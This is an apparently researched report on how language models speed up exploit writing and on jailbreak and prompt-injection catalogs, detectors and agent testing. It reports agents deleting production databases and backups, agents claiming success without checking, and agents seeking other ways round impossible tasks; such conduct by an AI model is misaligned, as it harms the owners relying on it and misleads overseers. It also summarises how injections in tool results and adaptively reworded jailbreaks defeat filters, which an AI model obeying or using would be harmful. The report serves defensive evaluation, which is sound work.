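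Models improved quickly after that. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the code of 920 vulnerable programs, without any record of the flaws. Each model had 90 minutes and $10 per program. The models found at least one flaw in 40% to 68% of cases, and they found and fixed the recorded one in 16% to 22%. GPT-4.1 had managed 3.5% on an easier task, although the two sets of flaws aren't identical. Progress was uneven, however. *ZeroDayBench* found that the slightly older GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet find and patch its 22 new critical flaws on their own.

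A record still helps a model exploit one particular flaw, but an attacker who wants to get into a server will use any flaw that works. Agents did this in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. Each agent received the code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw, and had to get its own code running on the target. Within two hours, and with standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Mythos Preview also broke into another 69 targets, and GPT-5.5 another 90, by a route other than the flaw they had been given.

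Switching the defences back on cut the 157 successes to 45 and the 120 to 21. The researchers had also arranged special access without the companies' safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. These protections matter a good deal, but an attacker may be able to use a model without filters.

### Working from the patch

*CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that finding a flaw by studying its patch used to take considerable expertise and often days or weeks of work, particularly without the source code.

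In June 2026 Anthropic measured how much its models had shortened the time needed to turn a patch into an attack. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the flaw it fixes. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes. Particle News clarifies that these successes were demonstrations of the flaws, from which the model built eight complete attacks. Each attack cost under $2,000.

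Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the flaws. Such ratings may be based on how much effort a human expert would need, so a team that postpones fixing these flaws could be relying on a difficulty that no longer exists.

The Decoder compares the eight attacks with Microsoft's automatic update service, which takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of registered devices. The model had finished all eight before the first device would have installed the patch automatically. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing what its models can do, but university researchers have found a similar problem on phones.

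*Aftershock* (2026), from the University of California, Riverside, started with public fixes to the Linux kernel, which Android phones use. From 152 candidate CVEs, the researchers reproduced 38 flaws on Android, and an AI agent built working exploits for 17 of them. The exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321. The fixes for those 17 flaws took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, about 300 times as long as the agent took to build an exploit.

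Only three of the 17 appeared in Android's own security bulletins. Anyone who relied on the bulletins would have missed the other 14. Leaving those out gave users no protection, because attackers could read all the fixes in the public Linux code.

For open-source software, the patch usually comes out before the record. Of the CVEs studied in *PoCEvolve* (2026), developers had fixed 97.1% before public disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days. The paper's system used only the fixes and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to produce working demonstrations for 58.4% of the flaws. A catalog that delays a record after the patch is public may therefore give attackers a head start.

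The faster an attacker can write an exploit, the more systems are still exposed when it's ready. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched systems install the fix every 10 days. If an exploit takes three weeks to write, 23% of systems are still exposed when it's ready, compared with 97% if it takes half a day. Leaving detail out of the record might delay the attacker by a day, which would lower the 97% to 90%. Without that delay, half of the remaining systems would have to patch roughly every six hours to bring the figure back down to 23%.

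### Agent software attacked within hours

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running several agents together. Its older server came with authentication switched off, so anyone who could reach it could start the agents' configured workflow. GitHub published the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-44338, at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. Clark (2026), of the security company Sysdig, reports in *CVE-2026-44338* that a scanner was searching the internet for the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes later. Sysdig runs monitoring systems to measure this delay.

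The scanner confirmed that it could get in without a password but didn't start a workflow. Clark interprets this as someone compiling a list of vulnerable machines to use later. At a minimum, an attacker could run up the owner's bill with a model provider, and could do much more harm through agents that have a shell or access to files.

Attackers targeted the flaw despite its moderate severity score of 7.3 (The Hacker News, 2026) and the project's small user base. The project had about 7,100 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. Clark reports similarly fast attacks on Marimo, LMDeploy and Langflow, and describes exploitation within hours as an emerging norm. That is far quicker than the 16 days in the old honeypot study, but a few fast cases can't establish a new average.

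The PraisonAI logs also don't show that AI played any part. Clark describes the activity as typical of a packaged scanner, and checking for a missing password takes a single request. AI probably saves attackers the most time on memory errors, which are hard to exploit. It probably saves less on flaws like this one, or on prompt injections that anyone can write in plain English, because attackers could already exploit those before defenders had much time to respond.

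The security company CrowdStrike has better evidence that attackers use AI agents. Cybersecurity Dive's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* describes four groups that CrowdStrike observed using agents in break-ins during 2026. One group, which targeted healthcare in Argentina, breached at least 15 organisations. CrowdStrike saw about three times as many of these intrusions in the second half of the year as in the first, although it published the figure in October, before the second half was over, and some of the increase may come from better detection. The article doesn't say how many break-ins began with a newly published flaw, so the role of catalogs is unclear.

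### What withholding detail still buys

If a model needs the record to attack, withholding detail gives defenders more time. GPT-4 in 2024 seemed to need the record, at least for the 15 flaws in the test. If a model can work from the patch, the extra time mostly ends when the vendor releases the fix. If it can find flaws from the code alone, secrecy lasts only until someone uses a model to search the right program. The strongest models of 2026 can often work from the patch and sometimes from the code alone, so the time gained by withholding detail depends largely on what the attacker can access.

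| What attackers can read | Example | What leaving out detail buys |
|---|---|---|
| Only the record | An assistant hosted by its vendor | The most time, since the record may be their only clue |
| The record and a compiled patch | Windows | Probably hours or days |
| The patch and the source code | PraisonAI, the Linux kernel | Very little |
| The source code, before any patch | An open-source framework with an unfixed flaw | The time until someone else finds the flaw |

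Rescorla's case for secrecy assumed that an attacker was unlikely to find the same flaw independently, so the last row of the table depends on whether AI has made this more likely. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 with no spending limit had the best result for finding and fixing the recorded flaw, at 26%. That is well above Ozment's 7.7% for human finders, but the two figures measure different things. The tests gave each model a program known to contain a flaw, whereas a real attacker has to choose where to look. But an attacker can also run several models many times. The chance of rediscovery is probably rising, which makes long periods of secrecy harder to justify.

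### Repair by the same models

Defenders can use these models too, and the models are generally better at repair than at discovery. When Shi and colleagues gave the 2026 models the crash log and an input that triggered the flaw, the models successfully patched 83% to 87% of the flaws. A patch counted as successful if it stopped the crash and passed the developers' tests. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes a system that repaired over 90% of 178 real flaws, and a separate study in which leading agents were notably better at patching than at exploitation.

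A record with a reproducible example gives a model repairing the vulnerability much of what it needs. The vendor should receive that example privately even if the public entry leaves it out.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good patch. A small fraction of the patches blocked the crash where it appeared but left the underlying bug in place. Agents also sometimes claimed success without checking. Someone who knows the code still has to review each patch, and many maintainers are already struggling with the number of AI-written reports.

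Models can also help a security team decide which flaws to fix first. An agent can try to exploit each flaw in a copy of the company's system with the usual defences switched on, and the team can start with the ones it manages to exploit. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the agent may have missed a way to exploit the flaw. In the ExploitGym tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable, and they succeeded on far fewer flaws than the best models.

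Matching records to systems may be the most useful job. The method in *Aftershock* identified Android flaws missing from the official bulletins, and a phone maker could run a similar search to find fixes it hasn't yet adopted. A company could also have an agent compare each new record with a list of its installed frameworks. This works much better if the record gives affected versions in machine-readable form, which is less certain now that the NVD analyses only some CVEs.

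A fix protects users only once it is running on their machines. A model can write a patch in an hour, but companies still have to test it and restart their systems. In the meantime, they may need a temporary protection that takes minutes to apply. According to Clark, the newest PraisonAI release on Python's public package index was still vulnerable when the advisory came out. Users could have protected themselves that afternoon by taking the old server off the internet. A catalog should put such instructions at the top of the entry.

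## Using and publishing collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections

An exploit for a software flaw stops working once the user installs the patch. A recorded jailbreak or prompt injection has no such clear endpoint, because a text that fails on one model may work on another, or work again after someone changes a few words. This limits how much defenders gain from a collection of attack texts and makes it hard to decide when publishing the collection is safe.

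### What the collections hold

Many jailbreaks come from ordinary users. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, about 79% of which posted only one. Another 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

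One of the sources was JailbreakChat, an enthusiasts' website that held 79 prompts and stopped updating after May 2023. Visitors voted on how well each prompt worked against ChatGPT, but a vote shows only that somebody got the prompt to work.

Some research benchmarks record more than the attack text. *JailbreakBench* (2024) also stores the model's response, a judgement of whether the attack succeeded, the settings used and the number of queries the attack took. *HarmBench* (2024) compares 18 automated attack methods on 33 models. A researcher can use these methods to generate new attack texts for a new model instead of rerunning old ones.

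Competitions add to these collections by having many people attack the same target. Mosscap, for example, is a large set of attempts to get a model to reveal a password. The shared target makes defences easier to compare, but attacks that extract a password may have little in common with attacks that steal a company's email.

Mozilla's bug bounty programme, the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), pays $500 to $15,000 for new flaws in widely used models and applications. A flaw must affect the latest generation of a model, so new submissions are more current than a forum archive. The programme's public entries include a classification and signatures for detecting the attack.

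Other researchers collect injections from live websites. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) has 38,675 pairs of web pages, one with an injection and one without, and 32,187 of the pairs use injections found on real sites. Each pair comes with a user's task and the attacker's goal.

| Kind of collection | Example | What an entry records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum archive | Shen and colleagues | Text, source and date | Many entries no longer work |
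| Enthusiasts' site | JailbreakChat | Text and visitors' votes | Little evidence of success |
| Research benchmark | *JailbreakBench* | Text, response, settings and success rate | Developers may train on it |
| Competition data | Mosscap | Many people's attempts on one target | The target may be artificial |
| Bug bounty | 0DIN | Affected models, class and detection signatures | Entries appear late |
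| Web collection | *BrowseSafe++* | Whole page, user's task and attacker's goal | Misses attacks nobody has noticed |

### How long an entry keeps working

When Shen and colleagues tested their collection on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Most had therefore become largely ineffective within a year of the first ones appearing. The best ones lasted longer, and one highly effective jailbreak had been online for more than 240 days.

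Slight rewording also reversed many of the failures. The most effective prompts now worked 47.7% of the time, but changing 5% of their words raised this to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular wordings more successfully than the ideas behind them.

*JailMeter* (2026) reports a similar decline for attack methods. It tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and they generally succeeded less often on newer models. But larger models could be more vulnerable to elaborate prompts because they were better at carrying them out. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains what the attacker asked for. A looser test would also count answers in which the model agreed but produced nothing useful, which would make old entries look more dangerous than they are.

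Neither test gives a general rate of decay, but a collection can still record when an entry last worked, on which model version and by what standard of success. Without those details, a team that sees 1,000 old jailbreaks fail can't tell whether its defence is good or the jailbreaks had already stopped working.

### Matching new inputs to known texts

The simplest defence searches incoming text for recorded attacks or phrases typical of them. It takes little compute, and a security team can add a new entry within minutes.

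In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases associated with injections, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed about 15,400 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Checking text against a short list of known templates can therefore look very effective. But they could only find injections that contained a phrase on their list, so the survey can't show how many others used different words.

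Only about half of the 31,206 matches were real injections. Many of the others were in tutorials, code examples or articles about prompt injection. Google (2026) had the same problem when it scanned the public web. An agent with a strict phrase filter might therefore be unable to read security news.

The injections that are easiest to match may also be the least dangerous. Khodayari and colleagues tested real injections on 13 models, which followed at most 8% of them, and only 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the web page's structure. Matching does much worse on subtle attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a matching filter caught about 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections across three benchmarks that its developers hadn't used to design it.

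### Training a classifier on recorded attacks

A classifier is a model that learns to separate attacks from harmless text. Its developers train it on examples of both, hoping it will recognise attacks with new wording.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). They took six jailbreak strategies and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers used these to train a classifier that screened prompts before they reached the main model. They averaged the results over three main models.

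The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies that the classifier hadn't been trained on. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the imitations and 1.3% of the time with the full set. A rival defence that used text patterns also did well on the original strategies, but its effectiveness fell much more on the altered ones.

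This is good evidence that one recorded example of an attack can help against close variants of it. It doesn't show that a classifier trained on five strategies would block a sixth, because every altered version came from a strategy the classifier had been trained on. The approach also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

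Attack classifiers do worse on less familiar material. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, then repeatedly trained a classifier on 17 of them and tested it on the other. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new, so the classifier scored harmless text above an attack about 22 times as often on new datasets.

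This is partly because the classifier could learn where a text came from instead of whether it was an attack. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, and a separate classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Anyone who builds a collection should therefore include harmless examples from the same source and in the same format as the attacks.

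*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 injection detectors on the kind of text an agent receives from its tools. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% in AgentDojo and 15.2% in a third benchmark.

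PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 full examples from BIPIA. These included none of the attacks in Liu's main test, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of 62 attacks from another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed those 62 attacks inside tool results, PIGuard detected 52.1% of cases whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Only nine attacks were missing from the training data, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that training on the text helped.

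Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, caught 82.2% of the injections in one and 100% in the other. Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and the parts of the detector's training data that contained agent or tool injections. However, the training data did include instructions planted in documents and tool results, so it had the same general form as the benchmark inputs. A payload collection would therefore be more useful if it kept the whole email or tool result around an injection, with private details replaced, rather than only the attacker's sentence.

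Even good detectors missed whole classes of attack. PIGuard caught 93% of injections that ask the agent to do an unrelated, harmless task, but the next best approach caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar failure on indirect hijacks, where one detector's AUC fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, and another's to 0.62. A general-purpose language model acting as a judge scored 0.909, but it also follows instructions, which gives an attacker another way to mislead it.

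Tests of detectors should also measure false alarms. At their default settings, PIGuard and another popular detector flagged about 30% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, which would have interrupted 60% and 69% of tasks. A fair test fixes the detection threshold beforehand, as *PIDS-Bench* (2026) does, and includes harmless text with suspicious wording, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does.

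### How an average hides the weakness

Suppose a defence blocks 98% of attacks from eight classes in its training data and 55% from two classes it has never seen. If a test has the same number of attacks from each class, the overall result is:

(8 × 98% + 2 × 55%) ÷ 10 = 89.4%

In a test with 1,000 attacks, 106 get through, and 90 of those come from the two unseen classes. A buyer might reasonably take the overall result to mean that the defence stops about nine in ten attacks of every kind.

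The overall figure also depends on the mix of attacks:

| Share of attacks from unseen classes | Blocked overall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95.9% |
| 20% | 89.4% |
| 50% | 76.5% |
| 100% | 55% |

A vendor could get the result in the first row by adding 30 more known classes to the test, without improving the defence. An attacker who discovers the weakness will use only the unseen classes, so the last row is the most relevant to a determined attack. If attempts are independent, three attempts from those classes have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

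The vendor should therefore report results for known and unseen attack classes separately. It could also leave each class out of training in turn, test on that class, and publish the lowest result along with the average.

### Training the model itself

A developer can also train the main model to refuse recorded jailbreaks and ignore recorded injections. The agent then needs no separate filter, and the model may learn to resist other attacks too. *JailbreakBench* gives such training as one reason to publish attack texts, which it suggests can serve as a starting dataset.

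Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The defences included prompts, filters and specially trained models. The researchers used three kinds of automated attack, which repeatedly revised a text based on the target's responses, and also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

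Training on known attacks gave little protection against adaptive ones. Fixed attacks succeeded against one trained model, Meta SecAlign, only 2% of the time, but an automated search for attacks raised this to 96%. Adaptive attacks on two other trained defences succeeded in every case tested. Of the four separate detectors, three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

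These figures are for a very capable attacker. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, and they gave the search against detectors each detector's confidence score, which a real product might not reveal. But the competition's participants had less information and still beat every defence they were given. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in each scenario at least one participant succeeded. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited protection against unsophisticated attacks.

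The results of Peng and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues are compatible because they tested different conditions. Peng and colleagues tested fixed variations by an attacker who received no feedback, while Nasr and colleagues tested unchanging defences against an attacker who kept trying. Neither experiment covers a developer who keeps updating its defence during an attack, as a real developer could. The outcome would then probably depend on whether the developer noticed successful attacks faster than the attacker found new ones.

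A better form of training generates new attacks against the model as it learns. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only this kind of training gave meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. *HarmBench* describes a version for language models that, at the time, gave the best resistance to one leading automated attack. This process can start from recorded attacks, but a developer who trains only on the recorded texts is likely to overestimate the model's resistance.

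### What developers report about current models

OpenAI now tests its models with attacks generated by another model, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in results published in August 2026. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in normal use. At 3.77% per attempt, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

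OpenAI has since described a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. An outside test is more convincing than a developer's own, but this result doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who studied it for a month.

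*BrowseSafe++* gives a reason to test how an agent behaves during a task as well as whether it can spot attacks. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a user's task. When the researchers revised recorded injections according to each agent's responses, the average attack success rate reached 78.79%.

Developers don't treat these improvements as a permanent solution. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a member of Google's security team describes injection as a problem that nobody can solve once and then stop working on.

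### Whether attackers use the public texts

In January 2025, Google's threat researchers reported a "handful" of cases in which hostile groups had used publicly known jailbreaks on its Gemini model. Computer Weekly describes one group that copied public prompts and added requests for code. Gemini provided a simple data conversion program but refused to write the same program in another language. Fortune (2025) reports that a group tried several public jailbreaks to get attack code in Python.

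These cases suggest that public texts gave the groups little help with Gemini. But Google could count only the attempts it recognised on its own service. It would not see a group running a downloaded model on its own computers, where an old jailbreak would keep working for as long as the group kept that model. Shen and colleagues also cite earlier research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services built on public models.

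Reuse is easier to see in web injections, although these aren't always attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on more than 1,000 hosts. But the sites' own operators placed about 81% of the injections in the study's main web sample, often to protect content or detect AI crawlers. The repetition also doesn't prove that people used a catalog, because they could have picked up such well-known phrases anywhere.

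When Google scanned the web for known injections, it found mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners, who weren't copying advanced techniques from recent research. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes this finding, along with a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint saw more organisation, with templates shared across several domains, which it took as a sign of common tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

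*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that users' jailbreaks were not much more complex than ordinary conversations, even in specialist communities, and did not grow more complex over time. One might expect such growth if public collections were steadily teaching people to write better jailbreaks. Its absence is weak evidence of safety, because a simple jailbreak can be just as harmful as a complex one.

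None of this research compares published attacks with similar unpublished ones, as some studies of software flaws do. The measured harm from published attack prompts is small so far, but the adaptive tests suggest that a prompt that fails can still help an attacker who uses a model to revise it. That risk is likely to grow as attackers automate more of their work.

### The case for publishing

Outsiders need the attack texts to check a claim that a defence works. Liu could explain PIGuard's high score only because both its training data and the benchmark were public. Of the 15 detectors, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had enough published material for this kind of audit.

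Nasr and colleagues make a related argument for publishing their attack methods. They accept that somebody could misuse the methods, but think withholding them would be more dangerous because developers would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. The argument is strong when a defence is already in use and its owner trusts the original test results. It is weaker for a large archive of working attacks, since a few examples may be enough to show that a defence fails.

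Small developers also benefit from public collections. A large AI company can hire testers and generate its own attacks, while a three-person company building an email assistant may depend on public examples. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such a company could get a lot from one good example of each attack strategy, but also that attackers could use a model to produce many variations of the same example.

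As with software flaws, private reports don't always get a response. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to four AI developers and a prompt-sharing website, and only one of the five had acknowledged them by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

### Delay, vetted access and partial entries

0DIN delays publication, with different rules for applications and models. It gives an application's vendor up to 120 days to fix a flaw. If it can't reach the vendor after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days. A flaw in a model has no deadline, and 0DIN publishes the details once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models.

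The model rule keeps jailbreaks that still work away from casual attackers, but it could keep one that is hard to fix secret for years. Users of less common models may still be vulnerable when the entry is published. In 2023, small changes made many of the blocked prompts work again, so catalog maintainers should test reworded versions before marking a flaw as fixed. They should also set a review date for each unpublished entry.

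Vetted access lets some defenders see an entry earlier. 0DIN gives affected vendors an overview and offers them the full report. A catalog could extend this access to academic testers and small developers who agree not to share the texts. Giving each recipient a few examples per class instead of the whole archive would limit the damage from a leak.

In the meantime, the catalog can publish the class of attack without the attack's text. 0DIN's public entries also have detection signatures, which defenders can use to search their logs. Signatures work best when an attack depends on exact wording, but attackers can also learn from a precise signature which wording to avoid.

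Age is a reasonable guide to how freely to publish the remaining jailbreaks and prompt injections. Those that fail on all widely used models, even after rewording, can be published in full for replication and training. Any that still work on a downloadable model deserve more caution, because its developer can't withdraw the copies already in use.

A catalog's curator should also keep some recent attacks out of every public release and use them only for testing. Developers could submit a defence and receive its score for each class of attack without seeing the attacks themselves. The curator would have to replace these attacks regularly, since a developer who submits many versions of a defence can gradually fit it to them.

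## Testing an agent against the catalogs

A collection of attack texts can show how well a model or filter resists those texts. The damage an agent can do also depends on its tools and permissions, so a company that deploys an agent has to test the whole system. The catalogs supply much of the material, but someone has to choose the entries that apply and turn them into tests.

### A procedure in seven steps

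Suppose a company has an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices from email, looks up orders in shared files and prepares payments. Its team could test the assistant as follows:

1. List every tool, data source and permission. Include access that the assistant has but rarely uses, such as the right to delete files, and mark everything that a stranger can write to, such as the inbox.
2. Select the catalog entries that apply, including accidents from the incident registries as well as attacks. An entry on poisoned memory doesn't apply to an assistant that keeps no memory, but the team should write down why it left the entry out.
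3. Turn each entry into a test with a starting state, an input and a measurable result. For EchoLeak, the team could plant a fake secret in the shared files, send a hostile email, ask the assistant an ordinary question and check whether the secret reached a test server.
4. Run each test repeatedly from the same starting state, since even 20 failed attacks in a row are compatible with one that works one time in seven.
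5. Keep some classes of attack back from the people who build the defences. Otherwise the result may only show that they tuned the defences to known attacks.
6. Report coverage next to the pass rate. Coverage here means the share of applicable classes that the team tested.
7. Rerun the tests after every change to the model, system prompt, tools or permissions. If the full set is too expensive, run the tests that involve the changed part, and save the full set for a new model, which could change any result.

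The sixth step matters because a pass rate is easy to misread. Suppose 16 classes apply to the assistant, and the team tests 10 of them 20 times each. If the assistant passes 191 of the 200 runs, its pass rate is 95.5%, but the tests cover only 62.5% of the applicable classes. All nine failures might also come from one class, which would have a failure rate of 45%. A useful report therefore gives the result for each class and lists the six untested ones.

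Incident records can be the hardest entries to turn into tests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public data leaves out sensitive details such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history. So a tester often has to guess what the agent had read before it went wrong, and should record that guess as part of the test.

### What scanners automate

Scanners can automate much of the repetitive work in the third and fourth steps. The open-source scanner garak, which NVIDIA maintains, has a library of attack prompts. It sends each prompt to a model several times and uses automated detectors to score the replies. A team can run thousands of known attacks without writing them and repeat the scan when the model changes.

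A scanner mainly tests what a model writes. An assistant might refuse a hostile request after it has already emailed the file, and a detector that checks only the reply would record a pass. To catch this, the team has to connect the scanner to the complete agent and check the mail server separately. The scanner also can't identify which of the agent's permissions are unnecessary or which catalog classes matter to the company. Its library of attacks is little help in finding out whether the agent will delete something important during an ordinary task.

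### The Agent Incident Registry

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), published in September, is meant to make incidents more useful to testers. Its website describes it as "CVE for agent incidents". Each record has a permanent number and standard fields for details such as the kind of agent, how the problem started and what followed.

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, CVE advisories, security companies' reports and court records. They found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

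The curators admitted a record only if they could retrieve a source and copy a sentence from it that established the event. They set aside 52 leads that lacked such a source. The rule keeps out rumours, but a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim. A second person checked every record but could see the original labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

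The registry's most useful feature is that it separates realized harm, which a real party suffered, from a demonstration that harm was possible. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented a loss. A coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database, which counts as realized harm. By contrast, *genai incidents*, another public dataset, lists disclosed vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as incidents alongside real breaches.

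| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations, only 5 involved realized harm, compared with 179 of the 202 field attacks and safety failures. Much of this difference arises because researchers usually try not to hurt anyone, and an accident that harms nobody may never become public.

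### Why the counts are not failure rates

Across the whole registry, 184 of 487 records (38%) involve realized harm. As with OWASP's incident data, this share can't be used as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

The share of records that involve realized harm also depends heavily on a few large sources. Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of these (24%) involve realized harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

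Comparisons between kinds of agent have the same problem. Among the 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involve realized harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. But most of the assistant records come from researchers' disclosures, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of disclosure types, the shares with realized harm were 45% and 42%. A buyer might mistake the raw gap for a measure of how dangerous autonomy is.

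All 487 records in the registry list the agent's access to tools as "unknown", and the sources for 390 of them don't establish whether a safeguard worked. A testing team can use the registry to learn what has gone wrong with coding agents, but not to find cases where the agent had the same permissions as the team's own agent.

The curators also work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they are using the registry to generate scenarios for their own testing method. They disclose this conflict of interest, and readers can follow the links to check individual records. However, a planned process for handling corrections independently of the company wasn't running when they completed the dataset. The website also recommends the registry for measuring trends, while the paper warns that changes over time reflect what people disclosed.

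### Auditing InjecAgent and AgentDojo

The registry is better for showing what a set of tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacks, and every case puts the attacker's instruction in a tool's reply.

The researchers sorted the tools by the kind of agent that would use them. They assigned 434 cases to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. These are three of the registry's twelve "surfaces", or parts of a system where an incident can occur. No cases covered the other nine, which include memory stores, plugins and systems with several agents.

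The number of cases is a poor guide to coverage. Adding one tool to InjecAgent would create 62 more cases without adding a new kind of attack. The count of three surfaces is also a judgement, because the benchmark runs on a generic test program that the researchers could have counted as a single surface. A team that audits its own tests should publish how it assigned them to surfaces.

The larger gap is that all 1,054 cases involve an attacker, while the registry has 92 failures without one. The paper's breakdown implies that 44 of the 92 involve physical machines run by other kinds of AI, and that in another 10 the AI system wasn't the one that acted. That leaves 38 in which a language model agent or similar system went wrong by itself. These are still too many to ignore, especially as 34 of them caused real harm.

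AgentDojo comes closer to how agents are used in practice. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases in simulated environments, and it checks what the agent did to the environment as well as what it wrote. But its security cases also depend on an attacker, and its ordinary tasks, which have no attacker, are meant to measure whether the agent can still do its job. Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm widen the range of attacks, but neither tests for security failures that happen without an attacker. Agent Security Bench covers ten scenarios and more than 400 tools, and AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests from users.

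### Testing for failures without an attacker

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. The company had a 30-hour outage. A tester who used only hostile inputs would have had no reason to try that task.

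Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery. For a case like PocketOS, a team could build a copy of its system with a test database, a production database and a credential that opens both, then ask the agent to clean up the test database. The agent would pass only if the production data and backups were unchanged. In some runs, the test database could be missing or the first command could fail, since an agent may behave differently when the obvious method doesn't work. To imitate the Replit case, the team could tell the agent that nobody may make changes that week.

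A test set should also include impossible tasks, because an agent that can't finish its work honestly may look for another way, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

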